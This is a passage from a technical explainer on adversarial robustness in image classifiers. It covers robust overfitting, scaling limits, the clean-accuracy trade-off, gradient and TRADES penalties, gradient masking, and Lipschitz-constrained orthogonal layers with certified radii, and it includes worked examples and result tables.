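| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

The gap on PathMNIST is so large partly because the older methods ran with the settings that had worked best in earlier research, mostly on other data. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings, but found either none that worked on PathMNIST or ones that did much worse on other collections. A one-step method that looks stable on CIFAR-10 may therefore collapse on new data, and only regular checks with PGD can show whether it has.

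### Robust overfitting

Training with a strong multi-step attack usually avoids sudden collapse, but the network still gradually overfits. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that after a certain point the network keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, accuracy on new images tends to keep improving, or at least not to fall, however long training lasts.

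On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the learning rate was first lowered, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. The same decline appeared on two other image datasets and with perturbations measured by Euclidean length.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured accuracy on attacked versions of them during training, and kept the version of the network that scored highest. This recovered almost all the lost accuracy. The network they kept scored 53.1% on the attacked test set, compared with 53.3% for the best version they could have picked using the test results.

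The finding changed how researchers interpreted several years of apparent progress. TRADES, a method that adds a penalty to the loss, had a reported accuracy under attack of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, and many regarded it as clearly better than plain adversarial training. Its designers had used a network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues also stopped plain PGD training early, it reached 57.7% with the same network design and the same attack. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains from virtually all recent improvements.

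The usual remedies for overfitting, namely penalising large weights, blanking out patches of images and blending pairs of images, all did worse when training ran to the end than early stopping did. Only additional data helped significantly. With early stopping and 500,000 extra photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier, accuracy under attack rose to 59.8%.

### Generated images and the limits of scale

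After finding that more training images help, researchers began to generate them. An image generator trained on CIFAR-10 can produce unlimited new pictures of the same ten classes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 300 million generated images, about 6,000 times the size of the original training set. The network reached an attacked accuracy of about 74% under AutoAttack, three percentage points above the previous record. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

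To find out how far this approach could go, they trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments, while B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Even with perfect generated images, this limit corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%.

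They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. This is around a billion times the computation they used, so the exact figure is unreliable. The estimate also assumes the same kind of network and training, and a better method would change it. Still, it is enough to show that scaling up the 2024 method was not a practical route to much higher robustness.

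The plateau has a second explanation. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images with which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fitted their original labels, which puts human accuracy on attacked images at about 90%. One perturbed horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them. The 8/255 limit should allow only changes that preserve the correct answer, but the study, though small, shows that it also allows some that alter it. A network therefore cannot reach 100% on this benchmark without giving answers that people would consider wrong.

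The record has improved only slightly since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies the internal features of an already trained network, as the most robust CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard. Its accuracy is 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images. The newest entry of any kind on the leaderboard is also from 2024.

Research since then has often used much smaller networks, whose results are far below the record. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard small network, on CIFAR-10. Plain adversarial training gave 85.04% clean accuracy and 44.28% under AutoAttack. Adding a module that rescales the signals inside the network raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 47.28%. The gain was 9.5 points under 20-step PGD, a weaker test,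 but only three under AutoAttack.

Salvatore and colleagues suggest why progress is so hard. They adjusted random noise until a network classified it as, say, a cat with at least 90% confidence, then measured in how many independent directions such images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they found about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of one class. If the images that a network classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space, some of them will lie close to any photograph of a dog. Across 18 networks, accuracy under attack was higher where the number of directions was lower, but even the most robust networks remained far above the figure for real photographs. The correlation fits their explanation but does not prove that reducing the number would make a network robust.

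### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust training normally report the clean accuracy of the robust network but not what an ordinary network would have achieved. Bunzel supplied the missing comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The measured loss in accuracy depends on the baseline, so he used several, including the best ordinary classifier on record for the dataset and an ordinary classifier with the same architecture as the robust model. The second comes closer to isolating the effect of the training.

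Nobody had published the ordinary accuracy of the exact architecture used in 94 of the models, so Bunzel used the accuracy of a related architecture instead. The last column below excludes those models. All gaps are averages in percentage points.

| Dataset and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or related architecture | Gap to exact architecture only |
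|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest change 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, largest change 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, largest change 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model overstates how much robust training reduces clean accuracy, because part of the gap comes from the robust models' older or weaker architectures. Comparing models with matched architectures is fairer, but it still isn't a controlled experiment. About a quarter of the robust models on the main CIFAR-10 list used additional training data, which probably raised their clean accuracy and made the drop look smaller. The figures for ordinary models come from different laboratories with different training recipes.

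Even so, training on worst-case examples clearly reduces accuracy on clean images, by an amount that varies with the task. The loss is greatest on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and smallest for the weaker Euclidean limit. It has also shrunk over time. The ten most robust models on the main CIFAR-10 list average 93.65% clean accuracy, which is 5.85 points below the best ordinary model and about half the gap for the list as a whole.

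### Is the trade-off inherent?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable for certain kinds of data. In their model of such data, each input has one strong clue to the label, which is sometimes wrong, and many weak clues that are reliable only in combination.

Suppose the strong clue is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak clues, each of which leans towards the correct label by 0.03 on average but varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. One weak clue is nearly worthless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it indicates the correct label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every value by 0.06 can change the average lean from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes a classifier that relies on the weak clues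 wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift barely changes the strong clue. A designer can therefore choose about 99.9% accuracy on clean data and almost none under attack, or 95% accuracy on both, and no amount of data or computation removes this trade-off.

Real images may not resemble this model. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between differently labelled images in several standard datasets. The distances were more than twice the usual ε, so the boxes around images of different classes do not overlap. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images therefore exists in principle, and they attributed the observed trade-off to training methods that fail to find it.

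The two results do not contradict each other. Separation means that a suitable classifier exists for the images in a collection, but it does not guarantee that a program can learn that classifier from a limited number of examples and apply it to new ones. Separation is also consistent with the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, because an altered photograph of a horse can stop looking like a horse without coming close to any other photograph in the collection.

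Experiments suggest that at least part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the training methods. In 2014, adversarial training with FGSM improved clean accuracy on MNIST, cutting a large network's error rate from 1.14% to about 0.78%, although nobody had yet tested such networks against multi-step attacks. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 45.8% accurate under attack, while MeanSparse reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. Since MeanSparse improved on both figures, the 2017 network was not at a fundamental limit.

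In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the CIFAR-10 training images that a network classified correctly but that an attack could make it misclassify with only a tenth of the usual ε. Reducing the perturbations on these images during training barely changed the network's final robustness, and a suitable reduction raised its clean accuracy. Reducing them on the remaining images badly weakened its robustness. Standard adversarial training applies the full ε to both groups, so it loses some clean accuracy on the borderline images for almost no gain in robustness.

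## How do penalties on a model's sensitivity work?

A sensitivity penalty is an extra term in the training loss that grows with how strongly a network's output responds to changes in its input. Training then favours weights that fit the examples and keep the output from changing sharply under small perturbations. Most penalties need less computation than the repeated attacks used in adversarial training, but a network can finish training with a small penalty and still have adversarial examples. For linear classifiers, however, a penalty can exactly match the effect of the worst-case perturbation.

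### The linear case

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If the label y is +1 or −1, the margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct. A perturbation δ adds y·wᵢ·δᵢ to the margin for each coordinate i. When each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, the lowest possible value of that term is −ε|wᵢ|, so

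$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; y(w\cdot x+b)\;-\;\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

If ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, the same argument gives ε times the Euclidean length of w. Each way of measuring perturbations has a matching way of measuring weights, called its dual norm.

Support vector machines include such a penalty. They minimise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), summed over the training examples, plus a multiple of the size of the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty equals the extra loss an adversary could cause by altering the training examples. The proof assumes that the adversary's changes to all the examples have a total size of at most c, and that no linear classifier gets every example right.

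Suppose the absolute weights add up to 3 and the budget c is 0.1, enough to lower one margin by 0.3. An example with a margin of −0.5 has a loss of 1.5, which the adversary can raise to 1.8. An example with a margin of 2 has no loss, and still has none if its margin falls to 1.7. The adversary therefore uses the whole budget on the first example, and the total loss rises by 0.3, exactly c times the sum of the absolute weights. If every example had a margin of 2, the adversary could not raise the loss at all, and the penalty would overstate the harm.

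Adversarial training gives the adversary a separate budget for each example. With m examples, the total disturbance can be m times the budget for one example, which Xu and colleagues consider too pessimistic when the disturbances are ordinary noise.

*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reviews similar equivalences for regression, and *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) states them as formulas. The lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, protects against changes of limited Euclidean length in each column of the data. Ridge regression, which penalises the Euclidean length of the weights, protects against changes of limited total size across the whole table. Choosing a penalty therefore means choosing which set of perturbations to protect against.

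### The input-gradient penalty

The loss of a neural network is often close to linear over short distances, so the same calculation applies approximately, with the gradient in place of the weights. Helland and VanHoudnos, in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, derive

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\approx\; L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_1$$

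where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The FGSM perturbation maximises this same linear approximation, so penalising the gradient is roughly equivalent to training on FGSM examples without constructing them. The designer needs to know how large the perturbations can be and how to measure them. For a Euclidean limit, the Euclidean length of the gradient replaces the sum.

Sensitivity penalties predate research on adversarial images. Drucker and LeCun penalised input gradients in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data, and called the technique double backpropagation because training has to differentiate a gradient.

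On the small two-input network, the gradient of the score at (1, 0.5) is (0, 2). With ε = 0.3, the predicted worst score is 1.0 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4, which is exact because neither relu switches between (1, 0.5) and the worst point, (1, 0.2). At (0.1, 0.2), where PGD could miss the worst case, the gradient is (1, 1), so the predicted worst score is 0.3 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.3. The true worst score is −0.2, because a relu does switch.

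The approximation can also fail when no ReLU switches on or off, because the cross-entropy loss is curved. The table below shows the predicted and true worst losses for ε = 0.3.

| Input | Output weights | Loss | Predicted worst loss | True worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1 and −1 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| (1, 0.25) | 1 and −1 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| (1, 0.25) | 10 and −10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.31 |

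Multiplying the output weights by ten changes no predictions. It reduces both the loss and the penalty to nearly zero, while the true worst-case loss nearly doubles. Training can therefore lower the penalised loss by scaling up the output scores, without making the network more robust.

Early results were poor. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with an earlier input-gradient penalty. The network's accuracy was 95.34% on clean images and 0% under a 20-step PGD attack with perturbations limited to about 8/255.

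Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, obtained much better results on ImageNet with a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image network. They started from an ordinary trained network and penalised the sum of the absolute gradient values, scaled by ε = 4/255. The table below compares this method with adversarial training using three-step PGD, giving accuracy under AutoAttack at three perturbation limits.

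| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training and took about 63% as long. The gap in robustness widened as the perturbations grew, as expected from a linear approximation. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result, because AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients.

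Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the improvement to smooth activation functions. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, whereas the slope of a GELU, which many newer networks use, changes gradually. They tested this by replacing the ReLUs in a ResNet-50, an older design, with smooth functions and training both versions with the same penalty and settings. With ReLUs, clean accuracy fell sharply and robustness barely improved. With GELUs, the network had nearly the same accuracy on clean and attacked inputs as its adversarially trained counterpart.

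### Random noise as a penalty

Training on noisy copies of the inputs also acts as a penalty. For a linear model with squared error, a target t and independent noise η of variance σ² in each coordinate, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+\eta)-t)^2\big]=(w\cdot x-t)^2+\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$$

Bishop showed in 1995 that a similar result holds approximately for neural networks when the noise is small, with the gradient of the output replacing the weights. The designer only needs to know the typical size of the noise, and training requires no extra derivatives.

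The penalty is far too weak to protect against a perturbation chosen by an attacker. For a score that sums the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, noise would have to be about 96 times as large as the attacker's shifts to change the score as much. If the attacker can shift each value by up to ε = 8/255, the noise would have to shift values by up to three times the full range from black to full brightness.

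Zhang and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with a penalty on how much its output changed when they added Gaussian noise. The network was 94.64% accurate on clean images but only 0.15% accurate under PGD attack.

### The cross-Lipschitz penalty

A prediction depends only on the differences between class scores, so a network can be robust even if its scores change sharply with the input. Suppose two classes have scores 5x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − x₂. Each score's gradient has a Euclidean length of about 5.1, but the difference between the scores is 2x₂, and its gradient has a length of only 2. A penalty on the separate gradients would mostly suppress the shared term 5x₁, which has no effect on the prediction.

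Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, therefore penalised differences between gradients. They proved that if a network predicts class c at x, no perturbation smaller than

$$\min\left\{\min_{j\ne c}\;\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\max_{z\in B(x,R)}\|\nabla f_c(z)-\nabla f_j(z)\|_*}\,,\;R\right\}$$

can change the prediction. Here f_j is the score of class j, B(x, R) contains every point within a distance R of x, and ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm of the measure of distance. The formula divides each lead over another class by the fastest rate at which it can shrink. The user can choose whichever R gives the largest guarantee.

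For the small network at (1, 0.5), with perturbations measured by the largest change, the score is 1.0 and its gradient has a dual norm of 2 everywhere within 0.5 of that point, so the formula gives a guaranteed radius of 0.5. This radius is exact because the score reaches zero at (1, 0). Hein and Andriushchenko proved the theorem for smooth scores, but their argument also works here because the score is continuous and its slope never exceeds 2.

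The penalty averages the squared lengths of the gradient differences over pairs of classes and training examples. It depends on the chosen measure of distance but not on a particular ε. It controls the gradients only at the training examples, but the guarantee depends on the maximum over a whole region, which requires a separate bound. Hein and Andriushchenko derived such a bound for networks with one hidden layer and noted that the computation grows rapidly with more layers.

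The same limitation applies to gradient penalties in general. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard result that, for a smooth function with one output, this constant is the greatest length the gradient reaches anywhere. Lowering the gradient at 50,000 training images therefore does not rule out a steep slope between them.

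### Penalising departures from linearity

Qin and colleagues addressed the weakness of the linear approximation in 2019 by penalising the approximation error as well as the gradient. The error is the largest gap in the perturbation set between the true loss and its linear prediction:

$$\gamma(x)=\max_{\delta\in S}\big|L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x,y)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big|$$

If no input value changes by more than ε, the worst-case loss is at most L + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ + γ. In the last row of the small-network table, the first two terms add up to 0.05, but γ is about 1.27. A penalty on γ would therefore detect the inflated scores.

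Finding γ requires a search over the perturbation set, and a search that stops too early underestimates it. Qin and colleagues therefore still needed PGD, but with fewer steps than standard adversarial training. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) describes this as adding a geometric penalty in exchange for a shorter search. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a related penalty, on differences between gradients at nearby inputs, to prevent the collapse of one-step training.

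Johnson and Rim proposed a penalty that requires neither a search nor derivatives with respect to the input. At each hidden layer, they subtract the values entering the ReLUs from the values leaving them. They pass this difference through the remaining layers with the ReLUs removed, which gives a shift in the class scores. They multiply the shift by a random number between −1 and 1 and add it to the scores. The penalty is the loss on the resulting scores, with the network's original prediction as the target. The random number does not correspond to any perturbation size, and the method uses no information about the perturbations except that they are small.

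At (1, 0.5) in the small network, both relus are active, so they pass their inputs through unchanged and the shift is zero. The penalty depends only on the part of the network's behaviour that the relus alter, so it does not capture the score's fall of 2 for every unit decrease in x₂.

On MNIST, this method took 12.7 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 110.5 seconds for adversarial training with 40 PGD steps. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with each perturbation's size expressed as a fraction of the image's Euclidean length.

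| Perturbation limit | Ordinary training | New penalty | Three-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that the penalty matches adversarial training up to a limit of 0.02. But an ordinary network is already more than 98% accurate at that limit, so these results are weak evidence of the method's strength. At larger limits, where the results are more informative, the penalty clearly improves on ordinary training but falls well short of adversarial training. Results on MNIST alone can't establish whether the method works on photographs.

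### TRADES

TRADES is the most widely used sensitivity penalty, and it contains an attack. Zhang and colleagues started by dividing a network's errors under attack into two groups: inputs it misclassifies without any perturbation, and inputs it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to change the prediction. TRADES has one term for each group:

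$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the network gives x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists match and grows as they become more different. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises disagreement between the clean and perturbed outputs, and β sets its weight.

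TRADES searches for the worst disagreement by running PGD within the perturbation set on every training image, so it needs the full definition of the set and about as much compute as adversarial training. The search starts from a slightly randomised copy of the image because the disagreement and its gradient are both zero at the image itself.

On the small network, moving the input from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.2) lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.73 to 0.60, which gives a divergence of 0.038. With β = 6, the penalty is 0.23 and the total loss is 0.54, close to the worst-case loss of 0.51. Unlike adversarial training, TRADES also penalises perturbations that make the network more confident in the correct answer. The penalty does not depend on the label, so training can also use unlabelled images.

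TRADES blurs the line between penalties and adversarial training. Adversarial training is itself a clean loss plus a penalty, since

$$\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=L(\theta,x,y)+\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x,y)\Big]$$

and the bracket measures how much an attack can raise the loss. TRADES replaces the bracket with a different measure of harm and gives it an adjustable weight. For very small perturbations, both methods reduce to penalties on derivatives. Helland and VanHoudnos show that adversarial training becomes the input-gradient penalty, while the TRADES term becomes a penalty on the squared sensitivity of the class probabilities. The practical difference is whether training searches for a damaging perturbation or relies on derivatives at the original image.

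Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, using 20-step PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 3 to 5 lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points and raised accuracy under attack by one point. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% on clean images and 56.6% under attack. Rice and colleagues later matched the 56.6% by stopping plain adversarial training early.

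### Gradient masking in TRADES

TRADES can also produce networks that only appear robust. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times with β = 3, changing only the random seed. One network scored 24.41% under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack, a normal difference. Another scored higher under PGD, at 28.72%, but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, alone reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.15%, a sign of gradient masking.

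To see how often this happened, Li and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of β and batch size (the number of images in each weight update). They counted a network as masked if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack.

| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
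| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Higher learning rates also made masking more likely. On CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes, masking appeared in only one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at β = 3 or 6. So the best-known TRADES results, on CIFAR-10 with β = 6, are probably not due to masking. The risk is greatest for users who lower β to preserve clean accuracy on a task with many classes.

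This masking probably occurs because the network produces both outputs that TRADES compares. Training can reduce the measured difference between them by making the outputs more alike across the whole perturbation set, or by making the loss surface so rugged that PGD no longer finds the points where they differ. In the masked runs, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on clean ones, so the attack was helping the network classify them. The same thing happens when one-step adversarial training collapses.

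Some networks recovered on their own after a single large weight update, which suggested a remedy. After each pass through the data, Li and colleagues estimate, to first order, how much further the loss could rise from the point where PGD stopped. A large value means the attack stopped too early. When the value exceeds a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the next ten batches to push the network out of the rugged region. With the seeds that had led to masking, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, almost the same as in normal runs.

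Talluri (2026) uses the same measure in *AUTO-ART* to check trained networks for masking before running slower attacks, but notes that no single procedure yet works for every kind of model.

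## How can a network be built so that its sensitivity is limited?

Constraint-enforcing methods build the network from layers that cannot magnify a change in their input by more than a known factor. This limit holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data, whereas a sensitivity penalty controls the network's slope only where training measures it. The limit also gives each prediction a certificate, a radius around the input within which the prediction provably cannot change. Most of this work measures perturbations by their Euclidean length.

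### The certificate theorem

Suppose the sign of a single score s decides the prediction, and the score has Lipschitz constant L. Moving the input by a distance d changes the score by at most L × d. The score therefore cannot reach zero until the input has moved by at least |s|/L, and this distance is the certificate.

With several classes, L limits the Euclidean length of the change in the whole list of scores. The quickest way to shrink the margin is to lower the leading score by some amount a and raise the runner-up by a. This costs a change of length a√2 and reduces the margin by 2a, so the margin falls by at most √2 for each unit of change in the scores. Brau and colleagues state the resulting theorem. If F is the list of scores and y is the predicted class, no perturbation shorter than

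$$\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

can change the prediction. For example, a margin of 0.6 in a network with L = 1 gives a radius of about 0.42. Computing the certificate takes one ordinary run of the network, whereas randomized smoothing, which certifies by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input, takes thousands.

In the small two-input network, the first layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). The result is √2 times as long as the input, because (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2(x₁² + x₂²). The relus never lengthen a change. The output layer subtracts one value from the other, which can magnify a change by another factor of √2, so L = √2 × √2 = 2. At (1, 0.5) the score is 1.0, so the certificate is 1.0 / 2 = 0.5. The nearest point with a score of zero is (1, 0), exactly 0.5 away.

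The certificate can be smaller than the true radius. At (0.1, 0.2) the score is 0.3 and the certificate is 0.15, but the nearest point with a score of zero, (0.1, 0), is 0.2 away. The certificate also depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the largest change to either coordinate, each layer has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. The certificate at (1, 0.5) is then 0.25, half the true radius.

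### Why an ordinary network's constant is too large

If one layer magnifies a change by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together magnify it by at most 6. Multiplying the layers' constants therefore gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, so designers usually rely on this upper bound.

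The product of the layers' constants can be far higher than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies its first value by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 100. Depth makes the problem worse. Fifty layers with a constant of 2 each have a product of about 10¹⁵, so a margin of 10 would certify a radius of less than 10⁻¹⁴.

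A better estimate would not help an ordinary network, because its true constant is also large. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for the standard network ResNet-56 and for a network with a constant of 1. The margin of ResNet-56 is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, which implies a constant of at least 100. The other network has a margin of only 0.34, but this certifies a radius of about 0.24. Designers therefore have to limit the constant during training, usually by giving every layer a constant of 1.

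### Dividing by the spectral norm

The simplest way to set a layer's Lipschitz constant is to divide its weights by their spectral norm, a method that Miyato and colleagues introduced for image generators in 2018. The training program estimates the norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector settles in the direction that the matrix stretches most. Stopping too soon underestimates the norm and therefore overstates the network's certified robustness.

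Dividing the weights of a network after training does not improve its certificate. Dividing each layer of the small network by √2 lowers L from 2 to 1, but it also lowers the score at (1, 0.5) from 1.0 to 0.5, so the certificate stays at 0.5. The division must happen throughout training so that the weights adapt to it. Training then cannot lower the loss by inflating the scores, which it can do with a gradient penalty.

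Spectral normalisation limits only how much a matrix stretches its input in the direction of greatest stretch, so the matrix can still shrink differences in other directions. For example, a matrix that preserves length in one direction and shrinks it to a tenth in another has a spectral norm of 1, but ten such layers can shrink a difference in the second direction to a ten-billionth of its size. This leaves almost no margin between classes that differ in that direction. Anil, Lucas and Grosse therefore recommend matrices that preserve length in every direction in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2018).

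### Turning free parameters into orthogonal matrices

A square matrix that preserves the length of every vector is called orthogonal. Its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. An ordinary training step would destroy orthogonality. Some methods penalize departures from it, which keeps the weights only approximately orthogonal. Others train an unconstrained matrix V and convert it to an orthogonal matrix W each time the network runs.

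Two standard conversions start with A = V − Vᵀ, where Vᵀ is V flipped across its diagonal. The Cayley transform and the exponential map are then

$$W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad W=\exp(A)=I+A+\tfrac{1}{2}A^2+\tfrac{1}{6}A^3+\cdots$$

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The Cayley transform works because Ax is always at right angles to x. By Pythagoras, x + Ax and x − Ax have the same length, and W turns the first into the second.

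For example, let V have rows (3, 0) and (1, 5). Then A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and the Cayley transform gives a W with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This matrix turns the vector (3, 4) into (4, −3), and both have length 5. The exponential map gives a different orthogonal matrix, a rotation by one radian. Training can change V in any way without affecting the guarantee.

Neither map can produce every orthogonal matrix. The first layer of the small network, divided by √2, is a reflection, which both maps exclude. The restriction is harmless here because swapping the two hidden units turns the reflection into a rotation, and the output weights can be swapped to match.

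Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use a different formula in their network, BRONet:

$$W=I-2V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

This W reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves vectors at right angles to them unchanged. V can have far fewer columns than rows, which saves memory. The formula is also exact, whereas a program has to truncate the exponential series. Lai and colleagues found that another rival method, which approximates a matrix square root step by step, could lose orthogonality when training began from ordinary random weights. A single layer of their design can produce only reflections of this kind, so BRONet depends on stacking many layers.

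### Updating weights so that they stay orthogonal

A third approach stores the orthogonal matrix itself and changes the training step. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, update each matrix X by

$$X\leftarrow X\exp(\Delta)$$

The program computes Δ from the gradient, keeping only the part that would rotate X. Because exp(Δ) is orthogonal, so is the new X.

The exponential is normally slow to compute, but large networks learn in small steps, so Δ is small and a few terms of the series are enough. The program stops at the squared term for the smallest updates and adds a third or fourth power for larger ones. For a 2 × 2 matrix and a rotation of 0.03 radians, stopping at the squared term stretches vectors by about one part in ten million. These errors build up over many steps, so after each pass through the data the program replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Without this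 correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

### What changes for convolutions

Image networks rely on convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. A convolution can amplify its input by more than the kernel's Euclidean length, so limiting that length does not limit the amplification to the same value. For example, a one-dimensional kernel with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has length 1, but it multiplies a row of equal values by 1.4 and shrinks values that alternate between 1 and −1 to a fifth of their magnitude.

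These two rows are examples of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform separates an image into such frequencies. A convolution that wraps around at the image's edges then becomes an independent multiplication at each frequency. If the layer has several channels (parallel grids of values, such as red, green and blue), each multiplication uses a small matrix. Trockman and Kolter applied the Cayley transform to each of these matrices in 2021, and BRONet applies its own formula in the same way. But every layer then needs a Fourier transform and its inverse, with arithmetic on complex numbers, even after training.

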